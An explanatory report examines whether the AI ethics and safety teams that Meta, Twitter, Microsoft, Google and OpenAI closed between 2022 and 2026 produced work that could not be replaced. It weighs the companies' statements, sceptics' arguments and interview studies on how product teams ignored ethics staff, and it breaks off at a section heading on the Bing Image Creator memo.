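# Did disbanded AI ethics and safety teams produce work that could not be replaced?

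## The teams that were closed and what each was for

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often employ people to study the harm their products might do. Some test systems for racial bias or help designers foresee misuse, while others study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. This work is called AI ethics, responsible AI or AI safety, among other names. Google and Meta (then Facebook) each set up a team for it in 2018, and Twitter did so in 2021. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed a team in July 2023 to study the control of superhuman AI.

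Since September 2022, these four companies and Microsoft have closed or broken up at least eight such groups. Many former members regard the closures as a serious loss. Another view is that little was lost, because the teams seldom changed a product or because other people could do the same work. The groups did quite different work, and each view is more plausible for some of them than for others.

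In this report, a *disbanded team* is a named group that a company closed, or split up so that no single unit still holds its remit, even if every member kept a job. A *central team* sits outside the product teams and advises or reviews many of them. *Embedded staff* are ethics or safety workers who work in a product or research team and report to its manager. Companies have often described a closure as a move from a central team to embedded staff. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording in which the executive John Montgomery told ethics staff, after a reorganisation in October 2022, that Microsoft was putting "more of the energy within the individual product teams". A *review body* is a standing committee that can approve, restrict or refuse a product or deal, which excludes advisers whom product managers may ignore.

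### Four kinds of group

Research groups study a company's systems and usually publish some of what they find. Twitter's Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, which was unrelated to the company Meta, was one such group. According to Gizmodo (2022), Twitter formed it in 2021 to audit its own algorithms for unintended harm and bias, and recruited engineers and researchers who had openly criticised the large technology companies. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, also ran a public contest in which outsiders looked for bias in a Twitter algorithm.

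The team was disbanded a week after Elon Musk bought the company. Gizmodo dates the dismissals to the evening of 3 November 2022 and the following day, at the start of the general layoffs. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, places them some days before those layoffs. Team members' posts, dated 4 November, support the later date. One member, Kristian Lum, wrote that the company had let all but one of them go. In a post quoted by The Quint, Musk blamed the layoffs as a whole on losses of more than $4 million a day.

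Meta's Responsible AI team did research and also worked on products. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists"), an essay by 波波夫 (2026) from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, follows the career of Chloé Bakalar, a political philosopher who joined the team in May 2019 and led work on ethics checks that covered a product from design to release. Meta began to decentralise the team in 2022. In March 2023 Bove could still quote a director of Responsible AI who called the work a priority, but Meta broke up the separate unit that November. 波波夫 attributes the break-up to Meta's wish to develop large models faster, though Meta did not give that explanation itself.

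Central teams that advise product designers write fewer papers and have more conversations. Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which was separate from its Responsible AI team, had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) describes how the team consulted privacy experts, academics and users about possible harms from new products and from changes to old ones. Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice-president, founded the team in 2018 and was still praising it publicly a year before Meta closed it in September 2022. Revenue was falling and Meta was looking for savings at the time, but the company said only that it remained committed to the team's goals.

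Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was the same kind of team. A separate unit, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's principles, but designers often could not tell what those principles required of the product they were designing. Ethics and Society helped them apply the principles and, in the words of a former employee, would "create rules in areas where there were none". It also devised a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms an AI product might cause and discussed them while they could still change the product.

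Platformer reported that the team had roughly 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and roughly seven after the October 2022 reorganisation moved most members elsewhere in Microsoft. About seven people were therefore left when Montgomery told the team on 6 March 2023 that it was closing. Most of the team's capacity had gone five months earlier, when he was still assuring staff that the team would continue.

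The remaining teams either checked projects already under way or were concerned with machines that nobody had yet built. Among the disbanded teams, Google's Responsible Innovation team came nearest to a review body. Google created it in 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract known as Project Maven, to check internal projects against the company's published AI principles. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that it carried out more than 500 reviews in its last full year, including one of the chatbot Bard. Most product teams did not have to consult it, however, so it falls between a central team and a full review body.

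Google split the team in January 2024. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that the team had about 30 people and that a tenth of them stayed while the rest moved to the trust and safety department, which deals with abuse of Google's services. That would leave about three people under the old name. The split counts as a disbanding only if those three were no longer responsible for all of the team's work, which seems likely, although a Google spokesman declined to say who would handle the reviews in future.

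OpenAI's Superalignment team did long-term safety research. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, and the team studied how to do this with a system more intelligent than its makers. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and dissolved it in May 2024, after both had left. On the day the news came out, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

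OpenAI later disbanded two smaller groups. AGI Readiness, which ended in October 2024, advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Mission Alignment, which ended in February 2026, had the job of promoting the company's stated mission, that such AI should benefit all of humanity. Both focused on the long term, but neither was a technical research team like Superalignment, and Mission Alignment was only loosely a safety research team.

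### Disputed and partial cases

Whether OpenAI has also disbanded its Preparedness team is disputed. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement added to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). Other coverage, such as *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), presents the closure as reported, not as announced by OpenAI.

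Google's Ethical AI research group lost both its leaders but was not closed, though it often appears in lists of closed teams. Timnit Gebru left in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021; *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes both departures as dismissals. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, the engineer Marian Croak, which Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, present as an attempt to steady them. The group still existed that April, when Samy Bengio, a research manager its members saw as an ally, resigned. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports his resignation and Google's claim to have hundreds of people working on responsible AI.

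Google moved a larger team to another part of the company without splitting it up. About 90 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says that Google assigned them to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September 2026. In April 2024, Google had moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind. Its chief executive, Pichai, wrote in *Building for our AI future* that they should be "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

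Two more cases are borderline. Amazon laid off an ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service, in March 2023, but Bove, citing the Financial Times, does not give the unit's size or remit. Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a security start-up, in June 2026 and let them go about four months later. A spokesman said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". This is the most recent departure of a whole safety group, but the three founders appear to have reported to two different executives, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, so it is doubtful that they ever formed one unit with one remit.

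In two other cases, both at OpenAI in 2026, individuals left but no team was closed. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers that October. OpenAI said the reason was a breach of trust, while the researchers said it was that they had put safety first. Bakalar, by then OpenAI's only full-time ethicist, had left in July.

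In the table below, a dash marks a gap in the news reports named above.

| Team | Purpose | What happened | People | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Find and address possible harms from products | Closure, September 2022 | About two dozen | None specific; Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals |
| Twitter, META | Audit Twitter's algorithms for bias and other harm | Layoff of all but one member, 3–4 November 2022 | — | Company-wide losses |
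| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Help designers apply the company's AI principles | Reduction in October 2022; closure in March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, then about seven | Ethics work should sit within product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Research on responsible AI and ethics checks on products | Decentralisation from 2022; break-up in November 2023 | — | — |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Review projects against Google's AI principles | Split, January 2024 | About 30 | To bring the work into the larger trust and safety programme |
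| OpenAI, Superalignment | Research on control of AI more intelligent than people | Closure, May 2024 | — | — |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advise on preparation for artificial general intelligence | Closure, October 2024 | — | — |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promote the company's stated mission | Closure, February 2026 | — | — |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (contested) | Assess and contain catastrophic risks from models | Reported closure, July 2026; OpenAI denies it | — | OpenAI says the team still exists |
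| Google, Ethical AI (not closed) | Research on the harms of AI | Loss of both leaders, 2020–2021; reorganisation, February 2021 | — | — |
| Google, AI responsibility (moved whole) | Test models for severe risks and study their effects on people | Transfer to global affairs, September 2026 | About 90 | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

The three disbanded teams with a known headcount each had about 30 people at most. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team while it was cutting about 10,000 jobs across the company.

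### Why one verdict may not fit all four

A research group is valuable for the findings that nobody else would have produced in time. Others can do some of its work, since a university can study a published language model as well as a company can. But an audit of how Twitter ranks posts needs data that outsiders can see only with Twitter's permission. The same group may therefore have done both replaceable and irreplaceable work in the same year.

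Advice to designers leaves much less documentation. If a designer drops a feature after an hour with an ethicist, there is no paper and often no other record, so a lack of public documents is weak evidence that a central team achieved nothing. The people who might replace the team are also different, because they are staff embedded elsewhere in the same company. They have the same access to plans and prototypes, but they may be less independent because their manager is usually the person who has to ship the product.

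A review team's authority matters more than its expertise. If a company closes one review team and gives another the same power to refuse a launch, it may lose very little. If the reviewers could never refuse anything, or product teams could avoid them, the company loses good analysis but no power to stop a launch. A count of reviews, even 500 in a year, is not enough to tell which case applies to Google's team.

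Long-term safety research is the hardest to judge by results so far. Superalignment focused on AI more intelligent than people, so changing few products in ten months would not be a failure by its own standard. Academics and rival laboratories work on the same problems and could plausibly replace its work, but only a few companies have the most advanced models.

Some teams also did more than one kind of work. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team posted its toolkit, which included the Judgment Call game, online for designers at any company to use. The team also advised on Microsoft's unreleased products, and that advice was available only while the company employed people to give it.

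## Who says little was lost, and what would make it true

Most of the executives who closed these teams have said that the work would continue elsewhere in the company, and few have publicly called it worthless. Outsiders have criticized the teams more bluntly, but they disagree about what was wrong with them.

### What the companies said

Microsoft's case has the fullest record, because Platformer obtained audio of John Montgomery's meeting with the Ethics and Society team after the reorganisation of October 2022. "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving," he told them. He said the reason for the change was speed, because chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society,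 and he refused because the pressure had not changed. Nothing Platformer quotes from him suggests he thought the team's work was redundant.

When the team closed in March 2023, Microsoft said that the number of people looking after its AI principles had grown, but it described their role in different ways. It told Platformer that these people, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting the principles into practice. In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), a spokesperson described them as "dedicated" to that purpose and called the change "adjusting team structures to be more effective".

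Someone accountable for a principle might spend an hour a year on it, while someone with a dedicated job presumably spends most of the week on it. Microsoft gave no numbers for either group. It also measured the growth over six years, so it could have had more such people than in 2017 but fewer than the previous autumn.

Meyer asked Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, how well Microsoft would cope. Bryson had visited Microsoft some years earlier and found that it had embedded ethical principles across the organisation, which supports the company's account. But she thought the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the team at the centre. This was an informed forecast, but her visit took place well before the reorganisation.

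Other companies said much the same with less detail. When Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a representative said that most of the team would get other roles, though Taylor reports that the company did not guarantee everyone a job. An engineer who changes jobs takes her expertise with her, but her new manager may not want her to spend time looking for harms. In March 2023 a Google spokesperson instead told Fortune (2023) that reports of cuts were "inaccurate" and that responsible AI remained a top priority. The same article includes ethics research teams among the projects that companies "deemed superfluous", but it quotes no executive calling them that or anything similar.

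OpenAI said that Superalignment's work would become part of its general safety research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, then published a statement promising to keep advocating AI safety. Neither said that the team's research had been a mistake. Some people argue that safety researchers work better inside ordinary research teams, but they still assume that the work is worth doing.

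Elon Musk does not appear to have commented publicly on the work of Twitter's META team. He attributed the layoffs to the losses of the whole company. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's former head, has said that some people see ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it is in fact scientific, in remarks that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) republished from Wired. But she was explaining why the team had worried about a change of leadership, and that worry is not evidence of what Musk thought of the team's research.

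Musk gave his opinion of safety teams in February 2026, when people were asking about xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023. The members of its safety team had left. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk responded that safety teams are powerless and fake, that companies use them only to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Former employees disagreed. One said that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, which cites The Verge. Musk did not address the claim that engineers were putting every change straight into the live product, according to thezvi.

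Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes Musk as calling the danger of AI "very significant at this point" that September, but Musk objects to separate departments. Microsoft's phrase "along with all of us at Microsoft" is a milder form of the same idea. Both are hard to check because, if a duty belongs to everybody, an outsider cannot single out one person and ask what they did about it.

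### Doubts about the work itself

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, thought the team was studying an imaginary problem. In a post that The Decoder quotes in its report on the closure, he wrote that people who gather in a room convinced of "an impending Great Evil" often "fall victim to a spiral of purity". He said their beliefs grow more extreme until these people become "toxic to the organization that hosts and funds them" and leave. The quoted passage does not mention Superalignment by name.

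This explains how a group becomes isolated, but an isolated group can still be right. LeCun gave his reason for thinking this one was wrong in another May 2024 post, replying to a researcher who was leaving OpenAI. The researcher had written that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun answered that they first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine cleverer than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which takes the exchange from the Wall Street Journal. He has also compared such research to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. Engineers made jet engines safe by improving actual engines over many years, and he thinks nobody can do the same for a machine that has no design.

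The force of LeCun's objection depends on how far away such machines were in 2024. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who took over Leike's role, thought that artificial general intelligence was possible within two or three years, and said that developers might want to slow down if it came early. The Decoder treats his view as evidence against the explanation that OpenAI closed the team because it had decided the danger was exaggerated. This is fair evidence, but Schulman was only one member of the leadership. LeCun's view has hardly changed. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him in 2026 saying that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, the technology behind chatbots, although he grants that they are superhuman at translation and some programming.

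If he is right that Superalignment's research had little value, it hardly matters whether anyone else could have done it. But he has given no reason to think that anyone else was doing it, which matters if he is wrong about its value.

Adam Shostack, a security specialist who used to work at Microsoft, makes a more practical complaint. *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, which he wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog after the 2023 cuts at Microsoft and Twitch, begins with a conversation from about twenty years earlier. At the time, Shostack strongly believed in code review, in which programmers read one another's code for mistakes. Michael Howard of Microsoft told him that the company did not require it because it did not scale. When Shostack later joined Howard's security team, the team thought mainly in terms of bugs, and at a meeting on his first day a colleague presented the number it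 had dealt with.

Shostack draws a theory about ethics teams from this. Software developers work from bugs, tickets and "stories" (short descriptions of something a user needs), which give them something to do. Responsible AI researchers often ask developers to "stop and reflect", which a developer cannot turn into a task and finish. Shostack thinks security specialists have learned to avoid this mistake by asking what can go wrong with a system and then what they are going to do about it. He wonders what would count as a "stop-ship" bug in an AI model, one serious enough to hold back a release, and admits he may have missed work that defines one.

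Shostack's theory is plausible, but he bases it on his experience in security and has not studied ethics teams. In support, he cites a former Microsoft employee who said designers could not tell how the company's AI principles applied to their work. Ethics and Society existed to solve that problem. The team also made suggestions specific enough to put on an engineering ticket. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, an image generator, it proposed that Microsoft block prompts containing the names of living artists. Staff told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, while Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Neither account suggests that the engineers could not understand the request.

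Even if Shostack is right about most ethics teams, his remedy is to give engineers better-defined tasks. Someone still has to define them.

### The charge of ethics washing

A harsher explanation for weak teams, which scholars call ethics washing, is that a company keeps an ethics programme for its reputation and gives it no power. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), found only 20 English-language documents in a large academic database that used the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and 15 of those defined it. Some definitions concern a company's intentions and others its behaviour. Biddle and colleagues prefer to look at behaviour because outsiders can observe it. They define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with that signal.

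Their main example is a council that Google announced in March 2019 to advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's developers could have ignored their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of objections to its membership. Biddle and colleagues call such a body a "symbolic" ethics office. They attribute its weakness to its place in the company and stress that its members may be thoughtful and sincere.

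Biddle and colleagues use a theory of power in organisations from Hickson and others (1971) to tell a symbolic office from a real one. A unit has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central. A unit is central if its work connects with that of other units and the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if the unit stopped. In a footnote, they apply this third condition to technology companies that created ethics offices, advertised them and then eliminated them. The companies apparently carried on without much disruption, and Biddle and colleagues count this as evidence that the offices were not central.

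That footnote comes close to an argument that little was lost, but it measures disruption to the company. If an ethics team's main effect was to delay risky launches, then closing it would let product teams ship faster and nobody inside would notice a problem, though the public might be worse off. A smooth closure is therefore good evidence that a company did not depend on its ethics team, but weaker evidence that the team did no good. Biddle and colleagues accept part of this when, in reply to an objection, they allow that even an office without power might lead some researchers to consider harms they would otherwise have overlooked.

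They ask how such offices could gain power, rather than concluding that companies may as well close them. They say three kinds of pressure might give the offices that power, from customers and the public, from governments, and from people a company needs to keep, such as major investors. They also point out that regulators can get information that consumers usually cannot. Their example of regulation is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires checks on high-risk systems before they reach the market, so companies that must pass those checks have a use for people who understand them.

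Other critics emphasize the law more. Biddle and colleagues list eight works that describe ethics washing as, at least in part, a way to forestall regulation, a complaint that assumes regulation is worth having. Shostack quotes a 2023 statement by the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google. In it, the institute called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. In a more recent version of the ethics-washing charge, Legum calls the safety measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 "relatively toothless", though he notes that Amodei has also asked the US government to regulate the industry.

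A critic could even welcome the closures. If a symbolic team helps a company hold off regulation, closing the team weakens that defence, and the public might gain. Biddle and colleagues do not make this argument, which would need evidence that legislators had relied on the teams and acted once they were gone.

### The argument in three premises

Taken together, these remarks suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

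1. The teams had little influence: they seldom changed a product, a policy or a launch.
2. Their research duplicated work that other people were doing, or would have done in time.
3. Other staff at the same company absorbed their duties.
4. Therefore the closures cost little.

None of the sceptics defends the whole argument. Executives assert the third premise and say nothing about the first. Shostack and the scholars of ethics washing give reasons to believe the first premise, and Musk combines it with an extreme version of the third. LeCun makes a separate complaint, that the problem was not worth working on yet. None of them argues much for the second premise, although it is probably the natural one to raise about a research group that published its results.

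The argument needs at least one of its three premises to be true of each valuable piece of a team's work. If a piece of advice would have changed nothing, it does not matter whether anybody else would have given it, and if a university was about to publish the same finding, it does not matter how influential the finding was. An audit of Twitter's private data, for instance, is hard to duplicate from outside, so a sceptic has to show that Twitter would have ignored the audit or that someone else at Twitter took over the task.

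A team may have little influence on products because it has little to say, or because managers reject its good advice. Interview studies of ethics staff give some idea of how often managers reject good advice. In both cases, little may be lost when the team closes, since the company was not going to act on its advice anyway. A small loss at closure therefore doesn't show that the team had little to offer. If managers were rejecting good advice, most of the loss came earlier, when the company decided how much authority the team would have.

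Even a team that lacks authority has some value, because a new law or chief executive could give it power. If the company has already closed the team, it has to find new people and wait while they learn how its products work. Nobody knows how likely any of these teams was to gain power, but a record of low influence does not reflect that possibility.

The first and third premises are also hard to defend together. They are consistent, since a company could hand a pointless duty to new people. But an executive who says that others now do the work implies that it ought to continue, and can hardly add that it never mattered. The reasons for the first premise can also weaken the third. Suppose that product managers ignored a central team because its advice delayed their launches. Embedded staff who give the same managers the same advice will cause the same delays, so the managers may well ignore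 them too. The fact that someone now holds the duty is therefore weak evidence that the work has any influence.

### Published work and future work

A team's published papers remain available to anyone after the team is disbanded, though people on both sides sometimes discuss its past achievements as if the closure had destroyed them. The company loses the work that the team would have done next.

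Three weeks before Musk took over Twitter, the staff of its META team released a paper on bias in content moderation through an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. Several more papers, on misinformation and algorithms, followed around the time of the takeover, according to Business Insider, citing Wired's interviews with the staff. "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists," one of those involved said. Publishing early put some of the work they would otherwise have published later out of the new owner's reach, so less was eventually lost.

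The laid-off staff could not publish what they had not finished. Fortune, citing Wired, reports that former employees said the team had been doing "important new research on political bias". The one member who survived the layoffs left later that November, so nobody from the team remained to complete it. How much Twitter's users lost depends on what the study would have found and on whether Twitter under Musk would have published it or acted on it. The right comparison is with the same team working for Musk, because the team as it was under the previous management would in one sense have been gone even if he had kept the staff.

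A disbanded team's past work matters here mainly as a guide to what it would have done next. If a group made one important discovery in three years, it might have made another in the next three, although its best work might also have been behind it. A list of the team's best papers therefore doesn't measure the loss, and neither does the fact that the papers are still online.

Published work can also go out of date. An audit of a ranking algorithm describes it as it was on the day of the test, and the company may change the algorithm the following month. An audit method stays useful longer, if someone still has access to the data.

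### Putting a number on the loss

The *counterfactual loss* from a closure is the value of what the team would have gone on to do, minus the value of what substitutes do in its place. If the team's work comes in separate pieces, such as reviews or papers, this can be written as a sum over all of them:

loss = sum of a × v × (1 − s)

For each piece of work, let *a* be the chance that it changes something, *v* the value of that change, and *s* the chance that a substitute supplies the same change in time to matter. The work's contribution is then *a* × *v* × (1 − *s*), which is small if *a* is small, *v* is small or *s* is close to 1. The sceptics' first premise amounts to the claim that *a* is small. Their second and third premises amount to the claim that *s* is close to 1, with outsiders as the substitutes in the second and colleagues in the third. LeCun's objection is that *v* is small.

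Suppose a team carries out 500 reviews a year, roughly as many as Google's Responsible Innovation team did in its last full year. The other numbers here are assumed and are not estimates for Google. Ten of the reviews change a launch. Nine of those changes fix minor faults and are worth 1 unit each, while one prevents a disaster and is worth 200. The team's successors catch a random seven of the ten problems.

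On these assumptions, *a* averages 10 ÷ 500, or 0.02. The ten changes are worth 209 units in total, so *v* averages 20.9 for a review that changes something. With *s* at 0.7, the expected loss is 500 × 0.02 × 20.9 × 0.3, or 62.7 units a year.

However, the loss is not 62.7 in any single year. Only two results are possible, and all the figures in this table follow from the assumptions above.

| What the successors miss | Chance in any year | Loss that year |
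|---|---|---|
| Three minor faults | 7 in 10 | 3 units |
| The disaster and two minor faults | 3 in 10 | 202 units |

In seven years out of ten, the sceptic looks right. The successors deliver 206 of the 209 units, nearly 99 per cent of the value, and anyone who inspects the company will find three minor faults and no disaster. After three years, there is still about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that the successors have caught every disaster. A few quiet years after a closure are therefore weak evidence that it was harmless, at least where most of the value lies in preventing rare disasters. If the largest change were worth 1 unit like the others, the loss would be 3 units every year and the sceptic would be right.

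The assumption most worth doubting is that successors miss problems at random. Large dangers may be easier to notice than small ones. If the successors always caught the disaster and missed three minor faults, they would still catch seven problems in ten, but the loss would be only 3 units a year. But the changes that matter most to the public may be the ones a product manager least wants, such as cancelling a launch, and staff who report to that manager may be slowest to demand them. If they always missed the disaster and two minor faults, the success rate would be the same, but the loss would be 202 units a year. A company could therefore prove that its new arrangements covered 70 per cent of the old team's work and still show very little about the size of the loss.

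Closing a team and denying it authority cause different losses. If the reviewers found serious problems in 50 of the 500 launches and product teams acted on only ten, closing the team puts those ten changes at risk. The other 40 were lost every year while the team was open, and a successor can't be blamed for them unless it had the power to require changes.

The formula does not count the bad idea a designer drops because she knows a review is coming, since that idea never becomes work for the team. It also does not subtract what the company saves on salaries. It does account for harmful advice. If a review stops a product that would have done more good than harm, *v* is negative, and closing the team is a gain on that item. LeCun's description of safety groups as toxic to their hosts would fit here if somebody could show it was true of Superalignment.

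The value of a change also depends on whose losses are counted. In the memo on Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's ethics staff warned that the tool could imitate living artists so closely that people could hardly tell the copies from the originals. They said this could harm both the artists and Microsoft's brand. A company that counts only the damage to its brand will value preventing such imitation less than the artists would. Microsoft's executives and former ethics staff could therefore agree about how often the team changed a product and how much of its work others now do, and still disagree about how much was lost.

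## How often product teams overruled or ignored them

Much of the support for the sceptics' first premise, that the teams had little influence, comes from people who did this kind of work. They describe in detail how colleagues ignored them but seldom say how often. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites one figure, from a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, 80 per cent of whom said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. This doesn't show what share of recommendations were rejected, because an auditor who had one in a hundred rejected counts the same as an auditor who had ninety-nine rejected.

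### Two interview studies

Ali and her co-authors, three of them at Stanford and one at Google Research, approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most had worked on responsible AI at technology or consulting firms, the smallest of which had about 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

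For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve other businesses. Several lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. The researchers left out lawyers, policy staff and anyone whose research had no connection to a product, so their findings apply better to a team like Microsoft's Ethics and Society than to one like Superalignment.

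Both studies found plenty of goodwill. Ali and colleagues report that product teams were mostly agreeable when ethics staff approached them, but that ethics staff had no authority to insist on anything and depended on personal relationships. Whether a problem got fixed could depend on who was on the product team.

Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately whether ethics staff had established regular practices and whether those practices changed products. Many had established such practices by setting up reviews, writing documentation and building measurement tools that several products could share. They had much less control over whether anyone fixed the problems they found, because fixes, unlike measurements, often disrupt plans. One staff member had got a fairness metric into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product. "Getting it included is one thing, having people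 take action on it is another," this person said.

These studies may overstate the problem. Ali and colleagues told interviewees beforehand that they were interested in organisational barriers, which encourages people to talk about barriers. Many people refused to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and they may have had different experiences. Ahlawat and colleagues borrowed part of their framework from the earlier study, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if they had started from different assumptions.

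Neither study names the companies, so readers cannot tell whether any interviewee belonged to one of the disbanded teams. Many interviewees in the later study admitted knowing little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so they could have had more influence than they realised, or less.

### How advice gets lost

Ethics staff usually had no product of their own. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed someone whose team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but had to look around the company for products to work on. A product manager decides what a product team builds and when, and controls the time and money needed for a fix. If a dataset turned out to be biased, someone had to persuade the product manager to pay for a new one.

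Appealing to more senior people did not always help. A former engineer and ethics worker, whom Ali and colleagues call Morgan, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

Some product managers may not have known of anyone to consult. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company, though six acquaintances are too few to generalise from. A director they call Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that fairness problems rarely arose at his company because it was well managed. Academics had, however, criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

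When product teams did ask for advice, they often asked after they had trained a model and shortly before they released it. Any fix then had to be rushed before the deadline, if it was possible at all. Interviewees in the same study had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage and could still change its direction.

Late consultation also changes the advice. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that nearly all product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end, so this person focused on fixes that were still possible and spent less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. Product teams presumably accept more of this advice, but only because it requires smaller changes, so even a high acceptance rate would be poor evidence of influence.

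Launch dates put pressure on everyone. Product teams typically worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. An applied scientist who joined a major launch recalled being told that release was three months away and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and formal release procedures. Another interviewee said that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to raise a problem in time.

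Harms are also harder to quantify than revenue. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James was an intern at a company that made its money from engagement, the time and attention users give a platform. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by letting harmful activity spread than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong during his internship, and without it the company kept favouring engagement. Success is no easier to prove, because nobody can count the harms that were prevented.

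These accounts partly support Adam Shostack's complaint that ethics staff do not give developers tasks they can finish. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, 80 or 85 per cent, and often there was no clear answer. But many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had done roughly what Shostack recommends, by building simple metrics into tools engineers already used and sharing blocklists for harmful content. Product teams could still ignore the results, so better-defined tasks seem to solve only part of the problem.

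### When product teams listened

A minority of ethics staff had more formal power. Some companies required a review before release, and reviewers could insist that a product team make essential changes first. Elsewhere, interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that three arguments worked: that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that the company was already in a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. One interviewee said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives.

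However, some harms do not fit any of these arguments. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem posed no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a part of the platform to improve its main metrics. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

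Some disputes ended in compromise. Before one generative AI product launched, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and wanted to sell it, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. A sceptic could call this a defeat on the main point, but it counts as influence under the definition used here, which is a documented change to a product that followed from a team's work. Outsiders would not have known about the change if the scientist involved had not described it to a researcher.

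### The Bing Image Creator memo

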